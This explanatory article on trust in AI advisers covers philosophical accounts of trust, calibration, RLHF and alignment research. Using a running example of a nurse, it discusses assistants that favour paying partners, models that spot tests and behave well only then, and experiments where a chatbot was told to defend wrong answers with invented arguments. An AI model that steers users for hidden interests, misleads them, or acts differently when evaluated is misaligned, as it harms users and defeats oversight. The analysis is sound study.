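# Trust in AI systems and the risks of relationships with them

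## What does it mean to trust an AI system?

People trust an AI system when they are willing to depend on it, with something at stake, because they expect it to do what they need. Researchers took up the subject in the 1980s. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) recounts that early studies from that time found people following computer advice that was clearly wrong. The subject has grown since, because many people now use chatbots, which run on large language models that produce text by predicting how a passage should continue. People ask chatbots for facts and advice, and some form lasting attachments to them. Companies also sell AI companions for friendship, romance or emotional support. A person may believe an AI adviser more, or less, than its accuracy warrants. A long association with an AI system may also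 change what the person thinks, feels and wants, which is a different risk from getting a wrong answer.

Suppose a nurse who is thinking of leaving her hospital asks a chatbot on Monday how many weeks' notice she has to give. On Wednesday she describes an offer from a private clinic and asks whether to take it. On Friday, after a quarrel with her manager, she writes to it at midnight because she cannot sleep and wants company. If the notice period is wrong, she may lose some pay, but she can check the figure in five minutes. She may lose years by following bad advice about the clinic, and nobody can check that advice beforehand. The midnight conversation hardly involves right or wrong answers, but in it she exposes her private life and, to some extent, her sense of who is on her side.

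Trust means accepting vulnerability to another party because one expects it to be able and willing to do what one depends on it for. Reliance means acting on what a system says or does, whatever one feels or believes about it. If the nurse copies the chatbot's notice period into her resignation letter while thinking that chatbots make things up, she relies on it without trusting it. She might also feel sure that it gave her good advice about the clinic but still do what her sister says. A system is trustworthy if it deserves trust, whether or not anyone trusts it.

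John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), an influential review of how people use automatic systems, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the machine, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a similar gap in a 1994 experiment, where information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Counting how often people follow a chatbot's advice therefore measures reliance, while a questionnaire about their attitude measures trust, and the results may differ. Mehrotra and colleagues find that researchers often confuse trust with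 reliance.

### Good will, and the grounds for expecting it

The philosopher Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trust is more than confident reliance. To trust people is to rely on their good will, rather than on their habits, fears or self-interest. Her example is a shop where someone has poisoned the food. Customers may have to keep buying there, and they can rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him careful, but they trust him only if they also expect him to want them unharmed. People whose trust is misplaced can be betrayed, not just disappointed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours merely relied on him when they used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

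Baier also analysed trust as a three-part relation: A trusts B with some valued thing C, and leaves B some discretion in looking after it. This explains how someone can break trust while meaning well. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because she thinks it would look better has taken charge of more than the parents entrusted to her. Someone who confides her troubles to a friend usually wants the friend to listen and keep quiet, and would resent it if the friend tried to remove their cause. The nurse entrusts the chatbot with a different thing each day: one number on Monday, a share in a decision on Wednesday, and something she would find hard to specify on Friday.

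*Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) explains Russell Hardin's view that a person who trusts another believes the other's interests include her own. This test is awkward for a commercial chatbot because the company behind it has its own interests. If a nurse uses the chatbot, the company's interest in keeping her as a customer overlaps with her interest in a good decision but is not the same.

Organisational psychologists wanted something they could measure. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor it. They named three grounds on which people judge others trustworthy:

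- **Ability** is skill within a particular domain. A gifted analyst may be the wrong person to telephone an important customer.
- **Benevolence** is wanting to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive.
- **Integrity** is keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable.

Mayer and colleagues give the example of a young employee choosing a mentor. If a highly skilled mentor with a spotless reputation has no attachment to the employee, the employee would hesitate to admit a mistake. A kind mentor without skill may harm the employee's career. Predictability does not make up for a missing quality, since employees avoid bringing bad news to a boss who always punishes them for it. Mayer and colleagues also proposed that integrity matters most early on, when the truster has little evidence of benevolence, and that benevolence matters more as the relationship develops. If that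 holds for chatbots, the longer the nurse talks to one, the more her trust will depend on whether it seems to care about her, which is the hardest of the three qualities to check.

They built this model for two people in an organisation, so applying it to software takes some care. Lee and See replaced ability with performance, integrity with process (whether the machine's algorithms suit the situation), and benevolence with purpose (what its designers intended it for). *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly distinguishes competence trust, which is trust in a system's skills, from alignment trust, which is trust in its aims or its developer's. Others have kept the human wording. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel* (2026), a study of an AI assistant that helps people understand Reddit posts, measured trust with statements such as "This AI assistant has my best interests in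 mind", alongside others about its honesty and expertise. People can evidently answer such items, but it is less clear what they are reporting when they agree with the one about best interests.

### How much trust is the right amount?

Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities "overtrust", which leads people to use the system where they should not. They call trust that falls short of those capabilities "distrust", which leads people to leave a useful system idle. As examples of overtrust, they cite the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it crashed the aircraft, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and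 rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

They argue that trust needs resolution and specificity as well as the right average level. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between degrees of capability. Someone who would trust a system that is right 60 per cent of the time almost as much as one that is right 95 per cent of the time has poor resolution. Specificity means that trust attaches to particular functions and moments rather than to the machine as a whole.

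Chatbots make it difficult to keep trust specific to a task. The nurse uses one program with one name and one fluent manner, but its accuracy about notice periods is weak evidence of its judgement about a clinic when all it has is her description. Reliability is hard even to define for the midnight conversation, because there is no correct answer to check against and she may feel comforted whether or not the habit is doing her any good.

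A tendency to trust does not necessarily put people at greater risk. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment with an automatic system of constant reliability, in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of the system's failures, while the others detected 18.7 per cent. They suggest, only as a hypothesis, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

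### Friends and services

Writing from a computer security perspective, Bruce Schneier (2023) distinguishes interpersonal trust from social trust in *AI and Trust*. Interpersonal trust is trust in a person's intentions, and it depends on morals and reputation. Social trust is confidence in the behaviour of strangers and organisations. Laws and security technology sustain it, and it works at a larger scale than friendship can. Asking a friend to take a package across town relies on interpersonal trust, while paying the post office to do it relies on social trust. Similarly, a diner can trust a restaurant without knowing the cook's character because health codes govern the kitchen.

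Schneier worries that people confuse trust in a friend with trust in a service, and that companies profit from the confusion. He expects AI to make this worse, because a chatbot talks like a person but is controlled by a company. If it recommends a hotel, the user cannot easily tell whether it did so because the hotel suits her or because the hotel paid. He concludes that governments should regulate the companies that control AI.

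Baier would call much of Schneier's social trust reliance, since it requires predictable conduct but not good will. Schneier's two categories also overlap. A patient trusts the licensing system behind her doctor, and usually hopes that the doctor cares what happens to her. But the distinction fits the nurse's week fairly well. On Monday she needs only a dependable service. By Friday she is treating it as a friend, though its rules and owner haven't changed. Schneier also claims that companies will exploit this confusion, a forecast based on their incentives and their record on the internet. The essay contains no measurements of chatbot users.

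### Is it a category mistake to trust a machine?

Some philosophers think that nobody can trust a machine. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports their view that talk of trusting an artefact is a category mistake, because genuine trust can only be placed in persons. Mark Ryan made a detailed case of this kind in *In AI We Trust* (2020), arguing against a European Commission expert group that wanted people to trust AI.

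Ryan divides trust into five components. The truster has confidence that the other party will do something, believes it competent to do so, is vulnerable to it, may feel betrayed if it fails, and believes that it has the right sort of motive. He grants that AI can meet the first three conditions but objects to the last two. If the motive must be good will, as Baier holds, the other party has to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it, and Ryan argues that a program without feelings cannot be moved by anything. If the motive must be a commitment to do what one ought, the other party has to be something that can appropriately be blamed, which Ryan argues AI is not. On a "rational" account, trust is only a prediction from past behaviour, but he considers this reliance rather than trust. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because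 he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour accurately but have no reason to trust him.

He also has a practical motive. If people call the AI itself trustworthy, then when it fails they will tend to blame it instead of the companies that made it.

Ryan's argument is strong on responsibility but weaker on feeling, because he largely assumes that AI systems have no feelings. He also limits his claim to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) offers a reply that doesn't dispute his premises about responsibility or feeling. It accepts that a technology cannot betray anyone as a person can, but points out that people who depend on a technology also trust its supplier. Ryan agrees that one can trust the organisations behind AI. So if the chatbot steered the nurse towards the clinic because the clinic had paid for it, she could fairly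 say that the company behind the chatbot had betrayed her.

The other reply concerns the person who trusts. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, whom Ryan discusses, held that machines can appear to people as something like social others and so receive a "quasi trust", whatever they are inside. Ryan answers that this is simply misplaced trust. Even if he is right, misplaced trust is a real attitude, and it has effects whether or not its object could deserve it. If the nurse believes that the chatbot wants the best for her, she may confide more and check less. A psychologist can measure that without settling whether a machine is capable of good will. Ryan's objection then applies mainly to the word "trustworthy". When someone calls an AI system trustworthy, the expectation that it is "willing" has to refer to the aims that training has produced in its behaviour and the aims of the company that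 runs it, rather than to kindness.

### Why people respond to programs as if to people

Asking a chatbot one question about notice periods does not create a relationship, but months of conversation with it may. Starke and colleagues (2024), in *Risks and protective measures for synthetic relationships*, define these relationships as "continuing associations between humans and AI tools that interact with one another" in which the tools influence people's thoughts, feelings or actions. The definition does not require affection or a belief that the AI is a person, so it covers someone who plans each working week with a chatbot as well as someone who calls one her boyfriend. Starke and colleagues argue that such relationships differ fundamentally from earlier interactions with machines, and that their risks include privacy breaches, psychological manipulation and the erosion of autonomy.

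A machine does not have to be clever for people to trust it. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that picked out keywords in what the user typed and used fixed rules to turn the sentence into a question or remark. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. If a user complained about their mother, it would ask to hear more about their family. ELIZA understood nothing, but Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it.

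In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford tested this sort of anecdote in experiments, under the slogan "computers are social actors". They took findings about how people treat one another and replaced one of the people with a computer. In one experiment, participants who had taken a lesson from a computer rated it more kindly when they entered the ratings on that same computer than on a different one, much as people are kinder about a teacher to the teacher's face. Lee and See describe another line of work, based on the finding that people like others whose personality resembles their own. Dominant users tended to prefer software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", and submissive users preferred "Perhaps you should do this". These experiments are evidence that people respond socially to computers by reflex, but they don't show that people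 become attached to them.

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's rules by hand, whereas developers of today's chat models use human ratings to shape much of how their systems respond. A language model first learns to continue passages from an enormous collection of text, and at that stage it is an erratic assistant. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* describes further adaptation, with techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, as necessary before it will work reliably as one. In the usual procedure, raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. The wider the gap between two scores, the higher the predicted probability that a rater would pick the higher-scoring answer (the standard formula makes that probability a logistic function of the gap).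 Finally, developers adjust the chat model in many small steps so that its answers earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for changing too much from the original model. The chat model therefore learns to give the kinds of answers raters tend to prefer. Raters prefer correct and clear answers, but they may also prefer warm, confident or agreeable ones, and a rater who compares two replies for a minute has no way of knowing how the advice worked out for a user or whether months of conversations did that user any good.

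## How does alignment research use the idea of trust?

A chat model trained on raters' choices may be very skilled and still give advice that serves somebody other than the user. Alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, therefore treats a model's skill and its aims as separate things for a user to judge. For example, a nurse who asks a chatbot whether to leave her hospital for a private clinic needs it to know something about nursing jobs and not to favour the clinic for reasons that have nothing to do with her.

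Researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research gave a detailed account of this kind in the trust chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, and several of them developed it further in a conference paper, *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024). They argue that a user's trust is justified when the user's evidence makes it reasonable. Evidence can mislead, so a person may have justified trust in a system that doesn't deserve it. By "justified" they mean only that trust is permissible, so the nurse might have good grounds for trusting the chatbot and do nothing wrong by declining to. The more evidence she has, the less she needs to trust, because trust covers what the evidence leaves uncertain.

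### Skill and aims, assistant and developer

Manzini and colleagues argue that users place both competence trust and alignment trust in an AI assistant and in its developer. They consider an assistant trustworthy if it can do what it is supposed to do and is aligned with the user's values and interests. The developer needs competence to achieve both, and alignment also requires the right motives and commitments. An assistant may therefore be misaligned because its developer has bad motives or doesn't know how to align it.

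Users overrate an assistant's competence when marketing exaggerates it or when the assistant produces fluent, believable text that is false. The danger is greatest on subjects they know least about. Someone who asks an assistant to manage her savings because she doesn't understand investments will have trouble recognising a bad plan. Users can also underrate an assistant. Someone used to an older version may not realise that an update lets it make payments or imitate her voice on the phone.

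An assistant's alignment can fail even when its developer means well. Manzini and colleagues imagine a medical assistant that was further trained on posts from a Reddit forum where people without expertise discuss medical problems. Its advice would probably sound convincing, but medical professionals would not endorse it. Manzini and colleagues class this as accidental misalignment, though one could as easily call it incompetence. One way to decide between the two is to ask whether the system could have given better advice. If it gives sound advice when a user tells it to answer as a careful doctor would, but otherwise imitates the forum, it has the skill and was trained to misapply it, which is misalignment. If it never learned any medicine, it is incompetent. The example also counts against the claim in the essay *Reasons not to trust AI* that people should expect an AI system's behaviour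 to follow its developers' interests, since dangerous medical advice would hurt the developer too.

Misplaced trust in a developer's competence gets less attention. A company may sincerely want to build a good companion for lonely people but employ nobody who knows much about loneliness. Manzini and colleagues think developers who serve needs as basic as companionship should work with specialists and with the people who will use the product.

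*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* illustrates a developer with the wrong aims using a holiday-booking assistant that favours airlines and hotels because they paid its developer for privileged access. The assistant is competent and does exactly what its developer wants, so it would pass a test of whether it follows the developer's intentions. The user also knows far less than the developer about what the system optimises for. The paper contrasts this with medicine, where professionals tend to share their patients' goal of better health and have a long tradition of norms about what makes a good doctor.

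Users of many AI products cannot tell who the developer is, because one company may build the underlying model and another may turn it into an assistant. If the assistant does harm, the model's builder may not have foreseen that use, and the company selling the assistant may not have full access to the model.

### A threshold for relying on advice

Ordinary decision theory shows how skill and aims combine. Let p be the chance that a piece of advice is good. Compared with ignoring the advice, a person who follows it gains B if it is good and loses L if it is bad. Her expected gain from following it is pB − (1 − p)L, which is above zero when

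p > L / (B + L).

If the nurse would lose as much from bad advice as she would gain from good advice, the threshold is 0.5. But she has more to lose, because the clinic might be a somewhat better place to work, while she could lose years to a bad move. If B is 1 and L is 9, the threshold rises to 9/10, or 0.9.

Suppose that p = c × a, where c is the chance that the chatbot has the skill to get this question right and a is the chance that its answer is aimed at her interests. Multiplying them assumes that they are independent. If c is 0.98 and a is 0.90, p is only 0.882, and the nurse would lose 0.18 on average by following the advice. Even with perfect skill, p would be 0.90 and she would only break even. With c at 0.98, she needs a to be above roughly 0.918 to come out ahead. The same chatbot easily meets the threshold for her question about notice periods, where she can check the answer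 and a mistake would do little harm.

The formula is too pessimistic in treating all misaligned advice as bad, since a clinic that pays for recommendations may also be a good employer. If misaligned advice turned out well half the time, p would be 0.882 + 0.05 = 0.932, and following the chatbot's advice would be worthwhile. But the formula also assigns the same loss to every bad outcome, which may understate the harm, because a system that steers people towards whoever pays may lead them into worse trouble than an honest mistake would. If misaligned advice still turned out well half the time but caused a loss above 15.4 whenever it didn't, following the chatbot's advice would again not be worthwhile. The nurse doesn't know these numbers, but she can at least see that more proof of the chatbot's skill would hardly help her and that she needs to know more about its aims.

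### Why a good record is better evidence of skill than of aims

If the chatbot has answered 50 factual questions for her, all correctly, she can safely conclude that its accuracy is closer to 98 per cent than to 80 per cent, at least for questions of that sort. A system with 98 per cent accuracy would get all 50 right about 36 per cent of the time, whereas one with 80 per cent accuracy would do so about once in 70,000 attempts.

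She has learned almost nothing about whether the chatbot favours clinics that pay. A chatbot with that bias would have answered the 50 questions just as well, because nobody pays for wrong answers about notice periods. When two hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence) leaves their odds unchanged, so a stays at 0.90 after 50 or even 5,000 correct answers. Lenders face the same problem with swindlers who promptly repay small loans before asking for a large one.

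The record does rule out cruder faults, since she would probably have noticed if the chatbot pushed products or flattered her in every conversation. But evidence about its aims has to come mainly from situations where the answer that serves her differs from the one that serves somebody else. Those situations are less common than factual questions and often have more at stake. With the clinic, she might also wait years to find out how good the advice was, and even then she couldn't tell whether bad advice came from bias or bad luck.

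### Where evidence about aims could come from

Users can hardly collect this evidence themselves, so Manzini and colleagues want others to supply it at three levels: the assistant's design, its developer's practices, and third-party governance.

At the design level, developers should do alignment research, test the assistant throughout its development and monitor it after release. They should also study how people respond to it, because tests of the model alone don't show this. For instance, an AI tutor's friendly manner may encourage children to work at their calculus without giving them false beliefs about what the tutor is.

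*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* argues that good design is not enough, because large models can behave in ways that nobody predicted and developers cannot foresee every use. An assistant that people use every day also gives its developer intimate knowledge of them. The paper therefore recommends that developers publish claims about their products precise enough for outsiders to refute, and have the models tested by teams independent of those who build them. Even then, developers have commercial goals and may have legitimate reasons for secrecy. The paper adds that developers who sign up to a commitment improve their reputation at once and suffer little if they break it. Regulators, auditors and professional bodies therefore have to check the claims, hold developers to account and give users a way to seek redress. These arguments come from people who worked for a company that sells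 AI assistants, which makes their doubts about self-regulation more persuasive.

Manzini and colleagues describe the resulting documents as a signal of trustworthiness rather than full proof, and they leave open how much testing is enough. In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024) give evidence a larger role. They hold that a trustworthy system is competent, responds to the morally important facts of its situation, and publicly provides evidence of both. On this view, a chatbot that met the first two conditions would not yet be trustworthy if its maker had published nothing about it. That seems to conflate deserving trust with being able to show it, but the difference has little practical use for the nurse, who can act only on what she can find out.

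Behavioural tests can distinguish between hypotheses that an ordinary record cannot. A tester could describe the same nurse and the same two jobs to the chatbot hundreds of times, and in half of the conversations include a hidden instruction mentioning that the clinic is a paying partner. If the chatbot recommends the clinic more often in those conversations, the tester has found the bias.

The value of a pass depends on how many misaligned systems the test catches. Suppose aligned systems always pass. If the test catches 80 per cent of misaligned ones, a pass raises a from 0.90 to about 0.978 and p to about 0.959, well above the nurse's threshold. If it catches only 20 per cent, a pass raises a to about 0.918 and p to exactly 0.9, where she again breaks even.

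That catch rate falls when models recognise tests. Test scenarios often contain giveaways, such as invented company names or a temptation that appears too conveniently. Since 2025, developers and outside testers have reported that advanced models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test, and a model may also detect the signs without writing about them. If a model behaves well only when those signs are present, its behaviour in a test doesn't show how it will treat the nurse. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because training may have taught the model to behave well in situations that resemble tests. The Volkswagen emissions scandal, which Manzini and colleagues mention as a case of betrayed customers, is a close parallel because the cars' software detected laboratory conditions and fully controlled emissions only then.

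Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, and monitoring after release avoids part of the problem, but it requires looking at people's conversations. No finite set of tests covers everything that users will ask. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* points out that failing to refute a claim does not show that it is true.

**Interpretability** is the study of the computations inside a model. Researchers could in principle use it to distinguish a chatbot that recommends the clinic because the hours suit the nurse from one that recommends it because the clinic pays, even if both write the same words. They can, for example, train a simple classifier to detect a pattern of internal activity that accompanies false statements. They can then strengthen or weaken the pattern and see whether the model's answers change.

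As of late 2026, researchers can explain parts of what large models do by studying their internals, but nobody can reliably identify a model's overall aims this way. An internal pattern that tracks false statements in the researchers' examples may miss a misleading answer in which every sentence is true. It is also hard to test a detector of bad aims, because researchers need models whose aims they already know, and they usually get those by deliberately training models to have bad aims. A model's written reasoning is easier to read, but it may omit what influenced the answer.

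**Outside auditors** can find facts that studying the model would not reveal, such as a contract between the chatbot company and the clinic. An auditor with access to accounts, training records and internal test results could collect evidence about the developer's aims as well as the assistant's. As of late 2026, auditors still depend heavily on the access developers choose to give them. They also lack settled standards like those financial auditors have, and a developer may update the model soon after an audit ends. When they examine the model itself, they have to use the same imperfect tests and interpretability methods as everyone else.

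### Is trust a confused idea?

All of this assumes that "trust" is a useful word. Ryan rejects applying it to machines. According to *Keep Trusting*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger did too, calling the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". In *On Trust* (2023), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, the alignment researcher John Wentworth finds the ordinary concept strange even between people.

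Wentworth considers what people mean when they say "I decided to trust her". He argues that beliefs should follow from evidence, so there should be nothing to decide. His best guess is that people have an unspoken contract in mind, in which the speaker agrees to tell the truth and the listener agrees to believe her and to punish her somehow if her claim proves false. The threat of punishment gives the speaker a reason to be truthful, which gives the listener a reason to believe her.

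Wentworth thinks such contracts rarely work. Many people cannot keep their side. His mother, for example, repeats claims from the news in good faith, but he considers those claims worthless. Others do not expect any penalty, and he suspects they would sound much less confident if someone offered them a bet. The contract also gives the person making the claim a motive to hide a mistake once they discover it. So he asks the narrower question of what process led this person to make this claim, and whether that process tends to produce true claims.

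Wentworth's question is a good one to ask about a chatbot. To answer it, the nurse would look into the text the model learned from, the raters' preferences and the company's business arrangements. But she would be looking for facts about skill and aims, so the question is still about competence and alignment. It also only helps her decide what to believe. Once she has settled on a probability of 0.882 that the advice is good, she still has to choose whether to act on it, and that depends on what she could gain and lose.

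A reader's comment on *On Trust* borrows a definition from security engineering, where a trusted component is one that can break the system's security. An assistant with access to someone's bank account is trusted in that sense, whatever that person believes about it.

*Caveat usor* (2023) argues that trust is a cluster of related attitudes, and that some of them can apply to AI systems even if others require the trusted party to have feelings and motives. One that can apply is an unquestioning attitude, in which a person stops asking whether someone or something is doing its job. Although the nurse cannot simply decide to believe the chatbot, she can decide to stop checking what it tells her. She has to make that sort of decision about most of her sources, because nobody can check everything.

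An older line of alignment research uses "trust" in a narrow technical sense, for the relation between an AI system and a more capable successor that it builds. The system cannot predict each of the successor's conclusions, so it needs general grounds for accepting them. Benja Fallenstein discussed this kind of trust in the 2013 post *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, and Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), studied how an agent could reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* explains that, for an agent that reasons by formal proof, trusting another agent means proving that the other agent's conclusions will be true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a formal system of the usual kind can prove "if this statement is provable here, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove.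 An agent therefore cannot give a blanket guarantee for its own rules of reasoning, or for a successor that uses the same rules or stronger ones. Even if it wants to build a better reasoner, it can trust only a strictly weaker one.

### When distrust is reasonable

Much of the work on trustworthy AI treats distrust as a problem that better design should solve. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* argues that distrust is sometimes the right attitude and that people should cultivate it. Its main example is a system that estimates a person's risk of various illnesses. Independent agencies have certified that the system meets every requirement, and a health insurer uses it to raise premiums or refuse cover. A customer may still have good reason to distrust it. The insurer would profit if the system overestimated her risk, even if it never does, and she cannot see how the system calculates her score.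 She may also believe that a machine should not make such a decision.

Manzini and colleagues' account has a gap here because it is about users, and the user in this example is the insurer. The system may be perfectly aligned with the insurer's interests, which is why the customer should be wary. Her belief that machines should not make such decisions also falls outside the calculation of p, because greater accuracy would not address it.

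*Healthy Distrust in AI systems* also rejects the idea that trust and distrust are two ends of one scale. A person who understands a system well may trust it with the tasks it was trained for and distrust it with others, and an accurate explanation of how it works may give them new reasons to distrust it. Lee and See similarly argue that trust should attach to particular functions of a machine, but healthy distrust also covers the purpose for which someone uses the system, and may lead people to ask whether anyone should automate the decision at all.

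Distrust can also do harm, and *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, a study of medical AI, treats it as something that people can misplace just as they misplace trust. Suppose the nurse ignored the chatbot on a question where a mistake would do no more harm than a good answer would do good. With p at 0.882 and both B and L at 1, she would give up an expected gain of 0.764. Manzini and colleagues worry that distrust may be concentrated among older people and communities that earlier technologies left worse off. If assistants become the way to reach healthcare or government benefits, people who refuse to use them could fall further behind. Yet a community with a history of bad treatment may also have better reasons for distrust than other people do, and it would be a mistake to treat its reluctance as ignorance. Whether its distrust is healthy depends on who runs the system and what they stand to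 gain, so judging distrust takes the same kind of evidence as judging trust. For the nurse, healthy distrust might mean asking the chatbot about the clinic and then ringing somebody who works there.

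## Do people trust AI advisers as much as they should?

Evidence that would justify trusting a chatbot is hard to get, so it matters a lot how people treat its advice before they have any. Psychologists studied this long before chatbots, and for some years their results seemed to conflict. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues let people stake a bonus on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model perform were less willing to bet on it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. The researchers called this "algorithm aversion". In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported "algorithm appreciation", finding that people gave more weight to numerical advice if they believed it came from an algorithm.

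Perhaps trust in a machine starts high and falls when people see it fail, which would reconcile these findings. Dietvorst's participants who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to choose it than those who had not seen it work. Logg's participants mostly never learned whether the advice was right.

### Advisers that are always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with chatbots in four experiments. They published their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days reaches half its final size. The answer is day 9, but day 5 is tempting. In a trial run, students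 got 47 per cent right, slightly worse than guessing.

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model. The researchers told it which answer to defend and allowed it to make things up. Over the first four conversations, it was either always right, right half the time or never right. It agreed with the participant's original answer in two of the four, so participants couldn't judge it by how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed. The table shows the percentage of participants who gave the adviser's answer after that conversation.

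| Experiment | Always right before | Right half the time | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: feedback, participant unsure | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| 2: no feedback, participant unsure | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3: feedback, participant sure and correct | 67 | not tested | 21 |
| 3: no feedback, participant sure and correct | 38 | not tested | 48 |
| 4: feedback, AI adviser | 90 | 55 | not tested |
| 4: feedback, human adviser | 51 | 45 | not tested |

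The first experiment used 123 psychology students and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The students learned the correct answer after every conversation, but they adjusted only slightly to the adviser's record. Of those who had just seen it fail four times in a row, 61 per cent still switched to its answer on the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, compared with about 40 per cent expected by chance. In a survey after the last conversation, the students who had this adviser rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

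In the second experiment, another 128 students had the same conversations but never learned the correct answers. The adviser's record now made no difference.

Jones and colleagues made persuasion harder in their third experiment, with 420 students. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 per cent on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, a previously helpful adviser persuaded 67 per cent of students to abandon their correct answer, and an unhelpful one persuaded 21 per cent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. The 67 per cent gave up a correct answer to follow an adviser with a perfect record. Their trust may look well calibrated, but a swindler could exploit it by first building a good record.

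Some students in this experiment saw only a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant", without any argument. With feedback, 25 per cent of them adopted the suggested answer if earlier hints had been right and 6 per cent if they had been wrong. Conversation was much more persuasive than a bare hint. The assistant's record had a similar effect whether students had a conversation or saw a hint, so they may simply have learned how often it was right, without forming any bond with it.

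### Compared with human advisers

In the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited adults online, with an average age of 37, and gave all of them feedback. Some talked to GPT-5 and others to another participant playing the adviser. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83 per cent of the time and the human's 65 per cent. In first conversations where adviser and participant disagreed, before either adviser had a track record, people ended up with the AI's answer 83 per cent of the time and the human's 50 per cent.

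A good record then helped the AI but hardly helped the human. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person. They also offer a more mundane explanation, which seems at least as likely. The human advisers were amateurs who had to defend an answer assigned at random, and about half the time they had originally chosen the other one. Their messages were a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, such as that Mount Everest isn't a mile tall, compared with about 5 per cent for the AI. Advisers get less credit for a right answer when they give bad reasons for it. The experiment therefore shows that people rely more on GPT-5 than on a stranger who knows no more than they do, but it didn't test how they would choose between GPT-5 and an expert such as a physicist.

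Reliance on the AI started high in all four experiments, so it had little room to rise, and feedback about failures lowered it. This fits the older work on algorithms fairly well. Jones and colleagues had expected the opposite, that people would start out wary and trust the adviser more as it performed well.

### Why people did not notice

People could tell true arguments from false ones to some extent if they knew the subject. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the truth of the AI's answer was independent of its record, and estimated that a true answer had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over a false one when the participant was 90 per cent confident, but only about 1 point at 50 per cent confidence. Participants were 90 per cent confident in only about a fifth of their answers, and 45 per cent of those answers were wrong. People also tend to consult chatbots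 about things they don't know.

People who resisted a false argument did not trust the adviser less afterwards. In the second experiment, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded participants in 53 per cent of their disagreements over the first four questions, compared with 83 per cent for the one that was always right. Yet by the fifth question both were equally persuasive. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

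Feedback didn't help people tell a mistaken adviser from a dishonest one. After the first experiment, students rated two explanations for the adviser that gave wrong advice: it had made errors, or it had followed instructions to mislead them. They found both about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although the second was true. In the terms used earlier, they had learned something about the adviser's competence but almost nothing about its alignment.

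Self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability did not make people harder to persuade either. People who said they enjoy effortful thinking were a little harder to persuade.

### How far the result carries

Deferring to the AI was sensible at first. Participants were right about half the time on their own, and the models could answer the questions correctly when not told to defend a falsehood. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, it is worth following any adviser that is right more than half the time. But participants relied on the AI just as much when its advice got worse.

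An adviser that is wrong every time is also unrealistic. Real chatbots answer most factual questions correctly, which probably makes their errors less frequent but harder to spot. The participants had no financial stake in their answers, and nobody measured whether their new beliefs lasted. All five conversations took place in one sitting, whereas people may use the same chatbot for years. Because the fourth experiment had no group without feedback, the only evidence that people fail to adjust without it comes from students at one American university answering puzzles.

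The design also removed clues that people can normally use to judge an adviser. In 2000, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger found that people who received advice on the dates of historical events could learn which human advisers were good without any feedback. An adviser who dates the American constitution to 1450, for example, is clearly unreliable. A choice between two plausible options reveals less about the adviser's quality, and a fluent explanation may make even a silly answer look reasonable.

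### What earns trust besides being right

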